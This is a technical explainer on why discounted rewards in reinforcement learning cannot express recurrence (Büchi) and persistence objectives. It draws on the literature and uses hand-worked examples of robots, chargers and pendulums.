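# Why discounted reward cannot express recurrence (Büchi) and persistence objectives

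## Discounted return, recurrence and persistence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward it receives after every step. The usual aim is a high discounted return, which is the sum of all the rewards, with each reward multiplied by a fixed factor a little below 1 for every step of delay. People who verify programs and control systems tend to write goals as conditions on everything that will ever happen. A recurrence, or Büchi, objective requires something to happen again and again forever, such as a robot returning to its charger. A persistence, or co-Büchi, objective requires something to become true eventually and stay true, such as a pendulum being upright, even if it wobbles at first.

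No reward with a discount factor fixed in advance makes optimal behaviour satisfy a recurrence or persistence objective in every environment where some behaviour would. Roughly, this is because a discounted return depends almost entirely on a finite initial part of a run, while changing any finite part of a run doesn't affect whether it meets the objective. This matters in practice because most learning algorithms take rewards as input.

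### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has finite sets of states and actions and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions. An objective defined over particular states makes sense only in one environment. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also give every state a label, the set of basic facts true there, such as "goal" or "safe". Each run then produces an infinite sequence of labels, which either satisfies an objective or does not.

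In this example, a robot has two states, dock and floor. In either state it can head for the dock or the floor. Heading for the dock from the floor succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays on the floor. Every other move always succeeds. Only the dock has the label g, for "goal".

A policy is a rule that picks the next action. The choice can be random and can depend on the whole history. "Leave when docked, head back when on the floor" is memoryless because it depends only on the current state. "Spend three steps on the floor after each charge" is not memoryless, because the robot has to count. The satisfaction probability of an objective under a policy is the probability that a run meets the objective. The leave-and-return policy visits the dock infinitely often with probability 1. Every attempt to dock could conceivably fail, but this has probability zero, because the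 probability of k failures in a row is 0.1^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current transition. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each step that ends in the dock and 0 for any other. Writing r_t for the reward at step t and γ for the discount factor, the discounted return is

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t.

With γ = 0.99 and a start on the floor, the expected discounted return is about 47.6 for leaving and returning, and about 99.9 for going to the dock and staying there. Both policies meet the recurrence objective with probability 1, so they are equally good by that standard.

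*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with a starker pair of policies. The first guarantees a goal visit every ten steps. The second has a one-half probability of visiting the goal at every step and a one-half probability of never visiting it. The first policy is better for a recurrence objective, because how often the visits come is irrelevant. But under the robot's reward with γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is about 10 for the first policy and about 50 for the second. This is a defect of one naive reward, and a cleverer reward might fix it in this example.

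### Infinitely often, and forever after

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, gives these objectives a compact notation. G means "at every step from now on" and F means "at some step, now or later". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate some classic control problems this way. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, getting a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging up a pendulum is FG up. Spelled out, the nested forms are:

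- GF g: for every step i there is a step j ≥ i at which g holds.
- FG g: there is a step i such that g holds at every step j ≥ i.

GF g therefore means "g holds infinitely often". The gaps between visits can grow without limit, so visits at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfy it. FG g allows any finite number of steps where g fails. A run that satisfies FG g also satisfies GF g, but the converse is false. For example, a robot that leaves the dock and returns infinitely often satisfies GF g but not FG g.

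The two forms are duals, meaning that FG g fails exactly when GF ¬g holds, where ¬g means "not g". If FG g fails, there is no step from which g holds forever, so every step is followed by a later one without g, and ¬g holds infinitely often. Conversely, if ¬g holds infinitely often, g cannot hold forever from any step. A policy's probability of achieving FG g is therefore 1 minus its probability of producing GF ¬g. Maximising one probability means minimising the other, so a theorem about rewards whose maximisation achieves GF g does not automatically give one about FG g.

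Plain reachability, F g, and safety, G g, are easier because finite evidence can settle them in one direction: a single visit to the goal permanently confirms F g, and a single unsafe step permanently refutes G g. This distinction matters in runtime verification, where a monitor watches a running system and reports a verdict as soon as it can. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) classes "s occurs infinitely often" as a property that finite evidence can neither confirm nor refute.

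| Objective | g has to hold | Can a finite prefix confirm it? | Can a finite prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, F g | at least once | yes | no |
| Safety, G g | at every step | no | yes |
| Recurrence, GF g | infinitely often | no | no |
| Persistence, FG g | at all but finitely many steps | no | no |

The last two rows hold because any finite prefix, however long, can be extended to satisfy both GF g and FG g, by making g true at every later step, or to violate both, by making g false at every later step. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses this pair of continuations to show that a monitor for "p now, and p infinitely often" can give a verdict only if p is false at the start.

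All this concerns sequences of labels, and someone who knows the environment may know more. If the robot falls down a stairwell with no way back up, an engineer with the floor plan can tell at once that the recurrence objective will fail, though the labels so far are compatible with success.

### Where the names come from

J. Richard Büchi's 1962 paper *On a Decision Method in Restricted Second Order Arithmetic* gave a procedure that decides the truth of any sentence in a fragment of arithmetic with variables for numbers and for sets of numbers. Büchi reduced every formula of that fragment to a standard form, which states that some sequence of machine states starts correctly, obeys a transition rule at every step and satisfies a marked condition infinitely often. Such a sequence is a run of a finite automaton on an infinite input, and the requirement that the marked condition hold infinitely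 often became known as the Büchi condition. A co-Büchi automaton accepts when its run stays inside the marked states from some point on.

The terms "recurrence" and "persistence" come from Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990), which classifies properties of infinite runs by how many of a run's prefixes must belong to a given set of good finite sequences. A safety property requires all prefixes to belong, and a guarantee property, the class that contains reachability, requires at least one. A recurrence property requires infinitely many, and a persistence property requires all but finitely many. Manna and Pnueli prove that the complement of any recurrence property is a persistence property, and vice versa. The typical examples are GF g for recurrence and FG g for persistence, and the literature on rewards mostly concerns these two.

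### How far a discounted return reaches

A run can be represented as a sequence with a 1 for each step at which g holds and a 0 for each step at which it does not. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) compares several ways to reduce such a sequence to one number. The limit superior is the largest number that appears infinitely often, and for these sequences it equals 1 exactly when GF g holds. The limit inferior is the smallest number that appears infinitely often, and it equals 1 exactly when FG g holds. Changing the first million entries affects neither value. A discounted sum gives earlier entries more weight, and the paper mentions it as a way to express that late failures matter less than early ones.

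How much less follows from a geometric series. Let all rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, and let two runs agree for their first n steps, so that their rewards at times 0 to n−1 are identical. Those terms cancel when one return is subtracted from the other. At each later time t the rewards differ by at most Rmax − Rmin, and the discount multiplies that difference by γ^t. So the two returns differ by at most

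(Rmax − Rmin)(γ^n + γ^(n+1) + γ^(n+2) + …) = γ^n (Rmax − Rmin) / (1 − γ).

This tail bound goes to zero as n grows, whatever the two runs do after step n. (In the language of analysis, the return is a continuous function of the run.)

To turn the bound into a number of steps, choose a tolerance ε, set the bound equal to ε and solve for n:

n = ln( ε(1 − γ) / (Rmax − Rmin) ) / ln γ, rounded up.

This n is the effective horizon, the number of steps after which all remaining reward can change the return by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 917 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 11,500 for γ = 0.999. The horizon grows more than tenfold because the largest possible return also rises, from 100 to 1,000, which makes 0.01 a smaller fraction of it.

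For the robot, a run that stays in the dock forever and a run that stays there for 917 steps and then never docks again have returns within 0.01 of each other, although only the first satisfies GF g. A run that docks only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also satisfies GF g, but its return is about 2.3. Larger rewards do little to extend the horizon, because it grows only logarithmically with their size. Raising the top reward from 1 to 1,000 adds 687 steps at γ = 0.99.

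Practitioners often quote 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the weights γ^t, as "the horizon". This gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. It is a reasonable time scale but a poor cut-off, because with γ = 0.99 about 37% of the total weight still lies beyond step 100. The rule of thumb omits a logarithmic factor. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) quotes a lemma of Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh that includes it, giving a horizon of (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(Rmax / (ε(1 − γ))). For the example above, this is 922 steps, slightly more than the exact 917. A quoted horizon is hard to interpret without its tolerance, which can also be defined in different ways. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), measures the tolerance as a share of the total weight, so the horizon is log_γ ε rounded up, or 459 steps for a share of 1%.

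An exactly optimal agent still takes any gain past the effective horizon, however small, if it gives up no other reward to get it, and the robot with γ = 0.99 will dock forever. The horizon also moves with the agent, so at step 917 the next 917 steps count as much as the first 917 did at the start. Discounting causes trouble only when the agent must sacrifice early reward for a benefit that lies mostly past the horizon.

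### Why anyone discounts

Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an infinite run usually diverges, and two policies whose sums are both infinite cannot be ranked by those sums. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, gives this as the reason for using either a discounted return or a long-run average. With rewards in [0, 1], a discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ).

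Discounting also makes the optimal values easy to compute. Let q(s, a) stand for the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write as

q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q(s′, a′) ),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Put two different guesses for q into the right-hand side. The rewards cancel, taking a maximum or an average cannot enlarge the gap between the guesses, and the factor γ shrinks it. So each round of substitution cuts the largest error to at most γ times what it was. This is the contraction property. It implies that exactly one solution exists and that any starting guess converges to it, with γ = 0.99 bringing the error below 1% of its initial size within 459 rounds.

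Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates q from experience, converges to an optimal policy for discounted rewards if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Other algorithms have a stronger guarantee, called PAC-MDP, which bounds with high probability the number of times their current policy is noticeably worse than the best one. Alur and colleagues note that for discounted rewards, some algorithms have a bound that is polynomial in the size of the environment and the required accuracy. Yang and colleagues point out that comparable guarantees for the long-run average need extra assumptions about the environment.

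Much of this depends on the discounted return being insensitive to the distant future, the same property that prevents it from expressing recurrence. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) replaces an infinite problem with one that stops after (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(4Vmax/ε) steps, where Vmax is the largest possible return, and the resulting error is at most a quarter of the tolerance ε. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) uses the bound γ^L/(1 − γ) on the error from stopping after L steps to extend guarantees from finite games to infinite ones. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the horizon formula to set the number of extra steps to simulate before ending an episode.

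### Giving the reward a memory

With or without discounting, a Markov reward cannot depend on the past. Suppose the robot should earn 1 for docking only if it has emptied a bin since its last charge. The same move from floor to dock must then earn 1 on some occasions and 0 on others.

A reward machine gives the reward function a finite memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a finite automaton that changes state according to the labels it reads and sets the reward from its own state and the current transition. In their example of coffee delivery in an office, the machine stays in one state until the agent picks up coffee, then moves to another and gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. If the agent breaks a decoration on the way, the machine stops and gives no reward. A machine with a single state gives an ordinary Markov reward. Because the memory is finite, it cannot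 hold an unlimited count of visits to a state. The machine also leaves the discounting unchanged. Two runs that agree for n steps take the machine through the same states and earn the same rewards up to that point, so the tail bound still holds.

Hahn and colleagues apply the same idea to the objective with a product MDP, which pairs each environment state s with a state q of an automaton that tracks the objective. The environment moves with its usual probabilities, the automaton updates from the label, and a policy on the product can depend on both states. For "visit the dock infinitely often and the depot infinitely often", two automaton states are enough, one for waiting on the dock and one for waiting on the depot. GF g alone needs only one, according to *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a guide to Spot, a software tool for such automata. The product is then identical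 to the environment, so hidden progress cannot explain any trouble with rewarding GF g. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG g, so one uses either a co-Büchi automaton or a Büchi automaton that guesses once when g will begin to hold forever.

A learner can run the product without knowing any transition probabilities, because the automaton's moves depend only on the labels of the states the agent visits. Alur and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to attach rewards to the product's transitions so that a high return roughly corresponds to acceptance by the automaton, and then apply a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

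## What it means for a reward to express an objective

Whether discounted reward can express recurrence depends on which comes first, the choice of environment or the choice of reward. Say that a reward and a discount factor suit an environment if every policy with the highest expected discounted return there also has the highest satisfaction probability. The following two statements then differ mainly in word order:

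- For every environment, there are a reward and a discount factor that suit it.
- There are a reward and a discount factor that suit every environment.

For both GF g and FG g, it is easy to prove that each environment has a discounted reward that expresses the objective. But no single discounted reward expresses it in every environment, which is what matters for writing specifications. A reward meant for every environment also has to depend on labels rather than on particular states.

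### Paying for the known answer

The proof that every finite environment has a suitable reward starts from a memoryless policy that is optimal for the objective. Such a policy always exists for GF g and FG g. With probability 1, a run ends up in some set of states that it keeps revisiting. GF g holds if this set contains a g-state, and FG g holds if it contains only g-states. So the agent should maximize its probability of reaching a suitable set and then circulate inside it, neither of which requires memory. The second part is less obvious, and Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove it in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* by showing that every suitable set contains a suitable subset where one fixed action per state is enough.

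Call the optimal policy π\*, and let it choose one definite action in each state. Define the reward as

r(s, a) = 1 if a is the action π\* takes in s, and 0 otherwise.

Following π\* earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. A policy that has probability q > 0 of choosing a different action from π\* at some step t loses at least qγ^t in expectation, so it is not optimal. Every optimal policy therefore agrees with π\* at every step with probability 1. It produces the same runs as π\* with the same probabilities, so it has the same satisfaction probability. This holds for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

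For the robot, one choice of π\* is to head for the dock in both states. With γ = 0.5 and a start on the floor, this policy has a return of 2 and the leave-and-return policy has a return of about 1.38. The robot docks infinitely often with probability 1 under both policies, so the reward makes a policy that meets the objective suboptimal. That is harmless if the designer only wants one optimal policy.

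Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same observation about tasks in general in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a task is defined as a single desired memoryless, deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal, and they call the question of expressiveness "rather trivial" under that definition.

This reward is useless as a specification because writing it requires already knowing π\*, which the learner is supposed to find. The reward can also become wrong when the environment changes. Suppose the robot can reach a charger by either of two corridors, each with a stairwell it might fall down. The best policy takes the corridor with the lower chance of a fall. If that is the left corridor, a reward for entering it is correct. But if someone leaves a toolbox there and a fall becomes more likely than in the right corridor, the same reward favors the wrong policy.

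The trick also requires a memoryless optimal policy, which some objectives lack. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step on the road, it can stay there or drive to the station, from which it returns to the road. A discounted Markov reward always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, but every such policy visits the station either never or infinitely often. So no discounted Markov reward expresses this objective in this environment, even when every probability is known. Le and colleagues prove that a Markov reward also fails under the long-run average, because a successful run ends up on the road forever and has the same average as a run that never visits the station. The obstacle is therefore the reward's lack of memory rather than discounting. If the state includes a finite count of visits, the agent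 has a memoryless optimal policy again, and the designer can reward that policy's actions at any γ.

### A penalty that stops working

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. A useful program works on all its inputs. A reward function that just rewards the policy already known to be correct in one environment is like a program that prints the correct output for one input.

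Their example shows how a more natural reward can depend on the environment. The agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, and it has two options at the start:

- The direct route passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal.
- The careful route avoids bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever.

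The direct route always violates the objective, while the careful one satisfies it with probability 1 − p. The careful route is therefore better for every p below 1. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state. The expected returns are

direct: −r + γ

careful: (1 − p)γ − p · r/(1 − γ).

Rearranging, the careful route has the higher return exactly when

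r · (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ.

Littman and colleagues use γ = 0.8. At a slip probability of p = 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the bracket is negative and no penalty works. Being stuck forever gives a total discounted penalty of 5r, so a 30% chance of it gives an expected penalty of 1.5r, which is worse than a certain, one-time penalty of r. Increasing r only makes the careful route look worse. In general, a working penalty exists only if p is below 1 − γ, which is 0.2 here.

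Littman and colleagues attribute the problem to the way rewards add up. The return includes a discounted penalty for every visit to a bad state, but the objective only distinguishes zero visits from one or more. This is almost the opposite of the horizon problem, since here the distant future counts for too much. With γ = 0.5, a penalty above 0.375 works even at p = 0.3. One bit of memory also solves the problem. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal only when it has visited no bad state, the direct route has value 0 and the careful route has value (1 − p)γ, so the careful route correctly ranks higher for every p below 1.

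The example covers only rewards with one bonus for the goal and one penalty shared by all bad states. A reward for choosing the careful route would work at every p, and so would a sufficiently heavy penalty on the one bad state along the direct route. Littman and colleagues also note that at p = 0.3 the designer could give the agent a reward of more than 0.48 per step for being in bad states, which produces the right choice for an absurd reason. The example is a good argument against tuning penalties by hand, and it helped motivate their logic, GLTL, whose operators expire at random times. But it doesn't prove impossibility, because an impossibility theorem has to cover every reward the designer could write down without knowing p.

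### Optimality-preserving translations

Alur and colleagues make "without knowing p" precise. In their setting, the learner knows the states S, the actions A, the initial state s₀ and the labelling L. It doesn't know the transition probabilities P, but it can sample them by taking actions and restarting. An optimality-preserving translation is a computable function that takes S, A, s₀, L and an objective φ, and returns a new specification φ′ such that, for every P,

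Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ).

Here M is the environment with transition probabilities P, and Π_opt(M, φ) is the set of optimal policies for φ in M. In the discounted case, φ′ consists of a reward machine and a discount factor.

This puts the quantifiers in a third order: for every choice of states, actions and labels, there must be a reward and a γ that work for all transition probabilities P. The designer may give every state its own reward and may choose γ after counting the states. This is much easier than finding one reward for all environments, but harder than finding a reward for a fully known environment. Alur and colleagues prove that discounted reward still can't express reachability in this setting, even with a reward machine. Rewarding the agent for following a known optimal policy π\* doesn't contradict this, because π\* generally depends on P.

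Every reward-optimal policy must be optimal for the objective, but the reward may leave out other policies that are just as good, as it did for the robot. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy reward-optimal, so it qualifies only if all policies have the same satisfaction probability. The definition doesn't restrict nearly optimal policies, so a translation could satisfy it even if a policy with almost the highest return had a satisfaction probability of 0.

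### Runs, policies and optimal policies

A designer could require more of a reward than the right optimal policies. The reward could have to rank policies correctly, giving one policy a higher expected return than another exactly when it is more likely to satisfy the objective. It could also have to rank runs correctly, giving every run that satisfies the objective a higher return than every run that violates it.

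When outcomes are random, maximizing expected return can select the wrong policy even if every successful run returns more than every failed run, because expected return depends on the sizes of the returns as well as their order. Suppose failed runs return 0 and successful runs return either 1 or 10. A policy that always succeeds with a return of 1 has an expected return of 1. A policy that succeeds only half the time, with a return of 10 when it does, has an expected return of 5 and is selected instead.

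A reward that ranks policies correctly also has the right optimal policies, but a reward can have the right optimal policies and still rank other policies incorrectly. Suppose the robot has γ = 0.5 and receives a reward of 1 for each attempt to head for the dock. Heading for the dock for three steps and then staying on the floor forever returns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, while leaving and returning forever returns 1.38. The optimal policy is right, but the first of these policies, which certainly fails, ranks above the second, which succeeds with probability 1.

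Skalse and Abate argue that a reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly in practice, because a learner rarely finds an optimal policy in a complex environment, such as a typical robotics problem. This gives designers a good reason to want a correct ranking, but an impossibility result is stronger when it rules out a weaker requirement. If no reward gets even the optimal policies right, then none can rank all policies correctly. The converse may fail, since a reward can get the optimal policies right while ranking others incorrectly.

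### Tasks as lists of policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) considers a designer, Alice, who chooses a reward to convey a task to a learner, Bob. Alice knows the environment completely, including the discount factor γ. Her task takes one of three forms: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of runs of some fixed length. All the policies are memoryless and deterministic. The paper leaves temporal logic to future work. Rankings of fixed-length runs could not express a recurrence objective, because no finite prefix of a run determines whether the objective is met.

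A reward expresses Alice's set of acceptable policies only if they all tie for the highest return and every other policy has a lower one. This is a stricter requirement than that of an optimality-preserving translation, but it is sometimes easy to meet. For the robot, starting on the floor, exactly two memoryless deterministic policies achieve recurrence: going to the dock and staying there, and going to the dock and then repeatedly leaving and returning. A reward of 1 for every move except staying on the floor makes exactly these two policies optimal within Alice's class of policies.

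Abel and colleagues prove that in other cases no Markov reward can do this. Their main counterexample has two actions and two states, both of which the agent visits. The acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is also optimal, although Alice wanted to exclude it. This is true for every γ. If Alice wanted only one of her acceptable policies to be optimal, she could reward the actions it takes.

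Another of their counterexamples requires a reward that separates two policies which differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. An optimality-preserving translation never has to separate such policies, because they produce the same runs.

Abel and colleagues show how to compute a suitable Markov reward in polynomial time when one exists. A policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to its state-action pair. Alice's conditions are therefore linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards, and linear programming either finds a solution or shows that none exists. Alice needs the transition probabilities to calculate the weights.

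The same paper contains a small example of the quantifier problem. Two environments have the same states and actions, and the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are reversed. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. This policy takes the agent to state 1 in the first environment and state 2 in the second, so the higher reward must be in state 1 for the first and state 2 for the second. Each environment therefore has a suitable reward, but no reward that depends only on the state works in both. Rewarding the desired actions directly would work in both, so the example depends on the restriction to state rewards. Abel and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that similar cases exist for richer rewards.

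### Comparing whole rankings

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including discounted Markov reward, reward machines and LTL. They say one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. The designer sees the environment before choosing any reward and any γ. This gives the designer more information than an optimality-preserving translation does, but the reward must reproduce the complete ranking, not just the optimal policies.

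They prove that discounted reward fails this test for LTL, using an environment with only two states. The agent starts in a home state, where it can stay or leave, and it can never return once it leaves. The objective is never to leave. A policy that leaves with probability α at each step satisfies the objective with probability 1 if α = 0. For any α above 0, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1, so the satisfaction probability is 0. The correct ranking therefore puts the policy with α = 0 first and all the others tied below it.

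The expected discounted return can't jump like this. For a tiny α, the agent almost certainly stays home for the first n steps, and the tail bound limits how much later steps can change the return. So as α shrinks to zero, the expected return approaches its value at α = 0. If all positive values of α have the same expected return, α = 0 must have that return too, so the policy that should rank highest ties with the rest. The argument holds for both Markov rewards and reward machines, at every γ below 1.

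Subramani and colleagues state the objective as a safety property, but it can also be stated as recurrence or persistence. Let g hold only at home. A run that stays home forever satisfies G g, GF g and FG g, and a run that leaves violates all three. The three objectives therefore rank the policies identically, and discounted reward can't produce that ranking.

A discounted reward can still produce the right optimum. Suppose the agent leaves home with probability α on each step and earns 1 for each step on which it stays home. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 100 for α = 0, about 91 for α = 0.001 and about 50 for α = 0.01. The policy that never leaves ranks first, as it should. But the return also ranks α = 0.001 above α = 0.01, although both policies fail with probability 1. This result therefore shows that a discounted learner's score would be a poor guide to how well an imperfect policy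 meets the objective. It doesn't show that a learner with a well-chosen reward would do the wrong thing in this environment.

LTL and Markov rewards can each express objectives that the other can't. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't. A formula therefore can't rank three such policies first, second and third, but a Markov reward can, by assigning 1, 0 and −1 to their respective actions.

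The comparison also helps separate the effect of discounting from that of memoryless reward. Subramani and colleagues adapt the task of using a different action in each state, and prove that reward machines can express the required ranking while Markov rewards can't. Adding memory to the reward is enough for that task, but it doesn't help in the two-state environment with no way home.

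## Small environments worked out by hand

The simplest evidence against discounted reward comes from environments small enough to solve with a geometric series. In the first three, the agent makes a single decision at the start, so finding the optimal policy means comparing the expected returns of two options. Randomizing doesn't help, because its expected return lies between those two.

These calculations cover every reward that depends only on whether g holds now. This class is narrow, but it includes every memoryless reward that a designer can define knowing nothing about the environment except the label g.

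### Why paying 1 per visit is enough

Suppose a step earns a if it ends in a state where g holds and b otherwise. The discounted return of a run is then

b/(1 − γ) + (a − b) · V,

where V is the sum of γ^t over the steps t that end with g true. The term b/(1 − γ) is the same for every run, since every run is infinite, so only the sign of a − b affects which policy wins:

- If a is larger than b, policies rank by their expected V, exactly as they would with a reward of 1 for g and 0 otherwise.
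- If a equals b, all policies tie, including those that fail.
- If a is smaller than b, an agent that could stay in a g-state forever or stay out of it forever would stay out.

Only the first case has any hope of expressing GF g or FG g, and it is equivalent to paying 1 per visit. So an environment that defeats this one reward at some γ defeats all the others in the class at that γ. In particular, adding a penalty for every step without g makes no difference. (It would matter if runs could end, because an agent that loses 1 per step has a reason to finish early.)

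### Delay

A robot has to choose between two chargers. The near one works immediately, for m steps, and then breaks for good. The far one gives nothing for the first d steps and then works forever. Only the far charger satisfies GF g. It also satisfies FG g, because the robot never leaves it, so this example counts against both objectives. The returns are

near: 1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1) = (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ)

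far: γ^d + γ^(d+1) + … = γ^d/(1 − γ).

The far charger has the higher return only if γ^d > 1 − γ^m. With γ = 0.99 and m = 10, the near charger's return is 9.56. At a delay of d = 233 steps, the far charger's return is 9.62, and the robot correctly chooses it. At 234 steps, its return falls to 9.52, so the robot chooses the near charger, even though that gives only ten charges and the far charger gives infinitely many.

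The table gives the shortest delay at which the near charger wins.

| γ | near charger works once | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 234 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 4,608 | 2,351 |

For any fixed γ, a long enough delay gives the far charger the lower discounted return, because γ^d shrinks to zero as d grows while 1 − γ^m does not change. If m and d are fixed instead, letting γ approach 1 sends γ^d to 1 and 1 − γ^m to 0, so the far charger has the higher return once γ is close enough to 1. Delay therefore rules out a discount factor chosen before the environment, but not one chosen afterwards.

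Planning with costs has the same problem. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent incurs a cost for each move until it reaches a goal and stops. Without discounting, circling forever has an infinite cost, so any route to the goal is better. Discounting makes the cost of circling finite. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per move, the total is 100, so an agent that minimizes cost would circle forever rather than finish immediately at a cost of 101. The paper compares discounting to potential functions, a navigation heuristic in which a robot moves downhill on an artificial landscape and can get stuck in a dip.

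### Frequency against probability

Raising γ is no help in the next environment. The robot can follow a patrol route that passes the charger on every tenth step, forever. Or it can jump across a stairwell. Half the time it lands at the charger and stays there, and half the time it falls and never charges again. These are the two policies that Hahn and colleagues compare, and the patrol is the better one for GF g. Their returns at any γ are

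patrol: γ^9 + γ^19 + γ^29 + … = γ^9/(1 − γ^10)

jump: 0.5/(1 − γ).

To compare them, divide both by 1/(1 − γ), the return of a robot that charges on every step. The jump gets 1/2. The patrol gets

γ^9 (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^10) = γ^9 / (1 + γ + … + γ^9).

The denominator has ten terms and none is smaller than γ^9, so the fraction is at most 1/10. At every γ, the jump therefore has at least five times the patrol's value. As γ approaches 1, the fraction only approaches 1/10, so even an 11% chance of landing would make the jump optimal.

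Raising γ toward 1 makes the robot look further ahead but doesn't fix the problem. The return multiplied by 1 − γ then approaches the fraction of steps on which g holds, which is still the wrong quantity to maximize. A larger reward for charging on the patrol route would fix this particular environment, but a reward based on labels can't provide it because both chargers have the same label.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a tighter version. One action leads for certain to a loop with a visit on every second step, starting immediately. The other leads with probability α to a state that counts as a visit on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The returns are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ). Voloshin and colleagues state that for any α between 1/2 and 1 the gamble is optimal at every γ. Their formulas give slightly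 less than that, since the gamble wins exactly when

α(1 + γ) > 1.

With α = 0.6, this requires γ to be above 2/3. At lower γ, the immediate first visit makes up most of the return, and the safe action guarantees that visit. The example still works because, for every α above 1/2, the gamble has the higher return at all γ close enough to 1.

*DeepLTL* (2024), which trains a single agent to follow many different LTL instructions, uses this environment with α = 0.99. The safe action then has the higher discounted return only if γ is below about 0.0101, so this time a designer would have to lower γ almost to zero. But even in the mildest version of the charger environment, where the near charger works once and the far one is a single step late, the far charger has the higher return only if γ is above 0.5, so no discount factor gives the right choice in both environments.

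Voloshin and colleagues respond with eventual discounting, which applies the factor γ only at visits and not during the steps between them. The safe action then returns 1/(1 − γ) and the gamble α/(1 − γ), so the safe action correctly ranks higher at every γ. But this is no longer a discounted return in the usual sense.

### Persistence

For FG g, the natural reward is 1 for every step on which g holds. Suppose the goal is to get a pendulum upright and keep it there. One controller lets it drop on the first step and then holds it upright forever, which satisfies FG up. Another lets it drop on every hundredth step forever, which violates FG up. Each controller earns 1/(1 − γ) minus the discounted number of drops:

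one early drop: 1/(1 − γ) − 1

a drop every 100 steps: 1/(1 − γ) − γ^99/(1 − γ^100).

At γ = 0.99 the returns are 99 and 99.42, so the controller that keeps dropping the pendulum forever gets the higher return. All its drops together lower its return by only 0.58, because the first comes a hundred steps in. This failure is specific to persistence. Both controllers satisfy GF up, so either would meet the recurrence objective.

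With a higher discount factor, γ = 0.999, drops every 100 steps reduce the discounted return by 9.5, and the right controller easily scores higher. If the drops come every 694 steps, the wrong controller scores higher again. As with the chargers, every γ fails when the drops are rare enough, though for any fixed spacing some γ works.

Adding uncertainty gives a case that no γ can fix. Compare two other controllers:

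- The careful controller achieves persistence with probability 0.95. When it fails, the pendulum is never upright.
- The wobbly controller achieves persistence with probability 0.9. When it fails, it drops the pendulum on every hundredth step forever.

The careful controller is better for the objective. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that chance decides between success and failure at the very start and that a successful controller has the pendulum upright from the first step. Multiply every return by 1 − γ, so that being upright on every step is worth 1. The careful controller then scores 0.95 at every γ. A failed run of the wobbly controller scores

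1 − γ^99/(1 + γ + … + γ^99),

which is at least 0.99, for the same reason that the patrol never got above 1/10. So the wobbly controller scores at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999, and it wins at every γ.

The wobbly controller can score above 0.95 even if its probability of persistence is zero. If it drops the pendulum on every hundredth step, it still scores at least 0.99.

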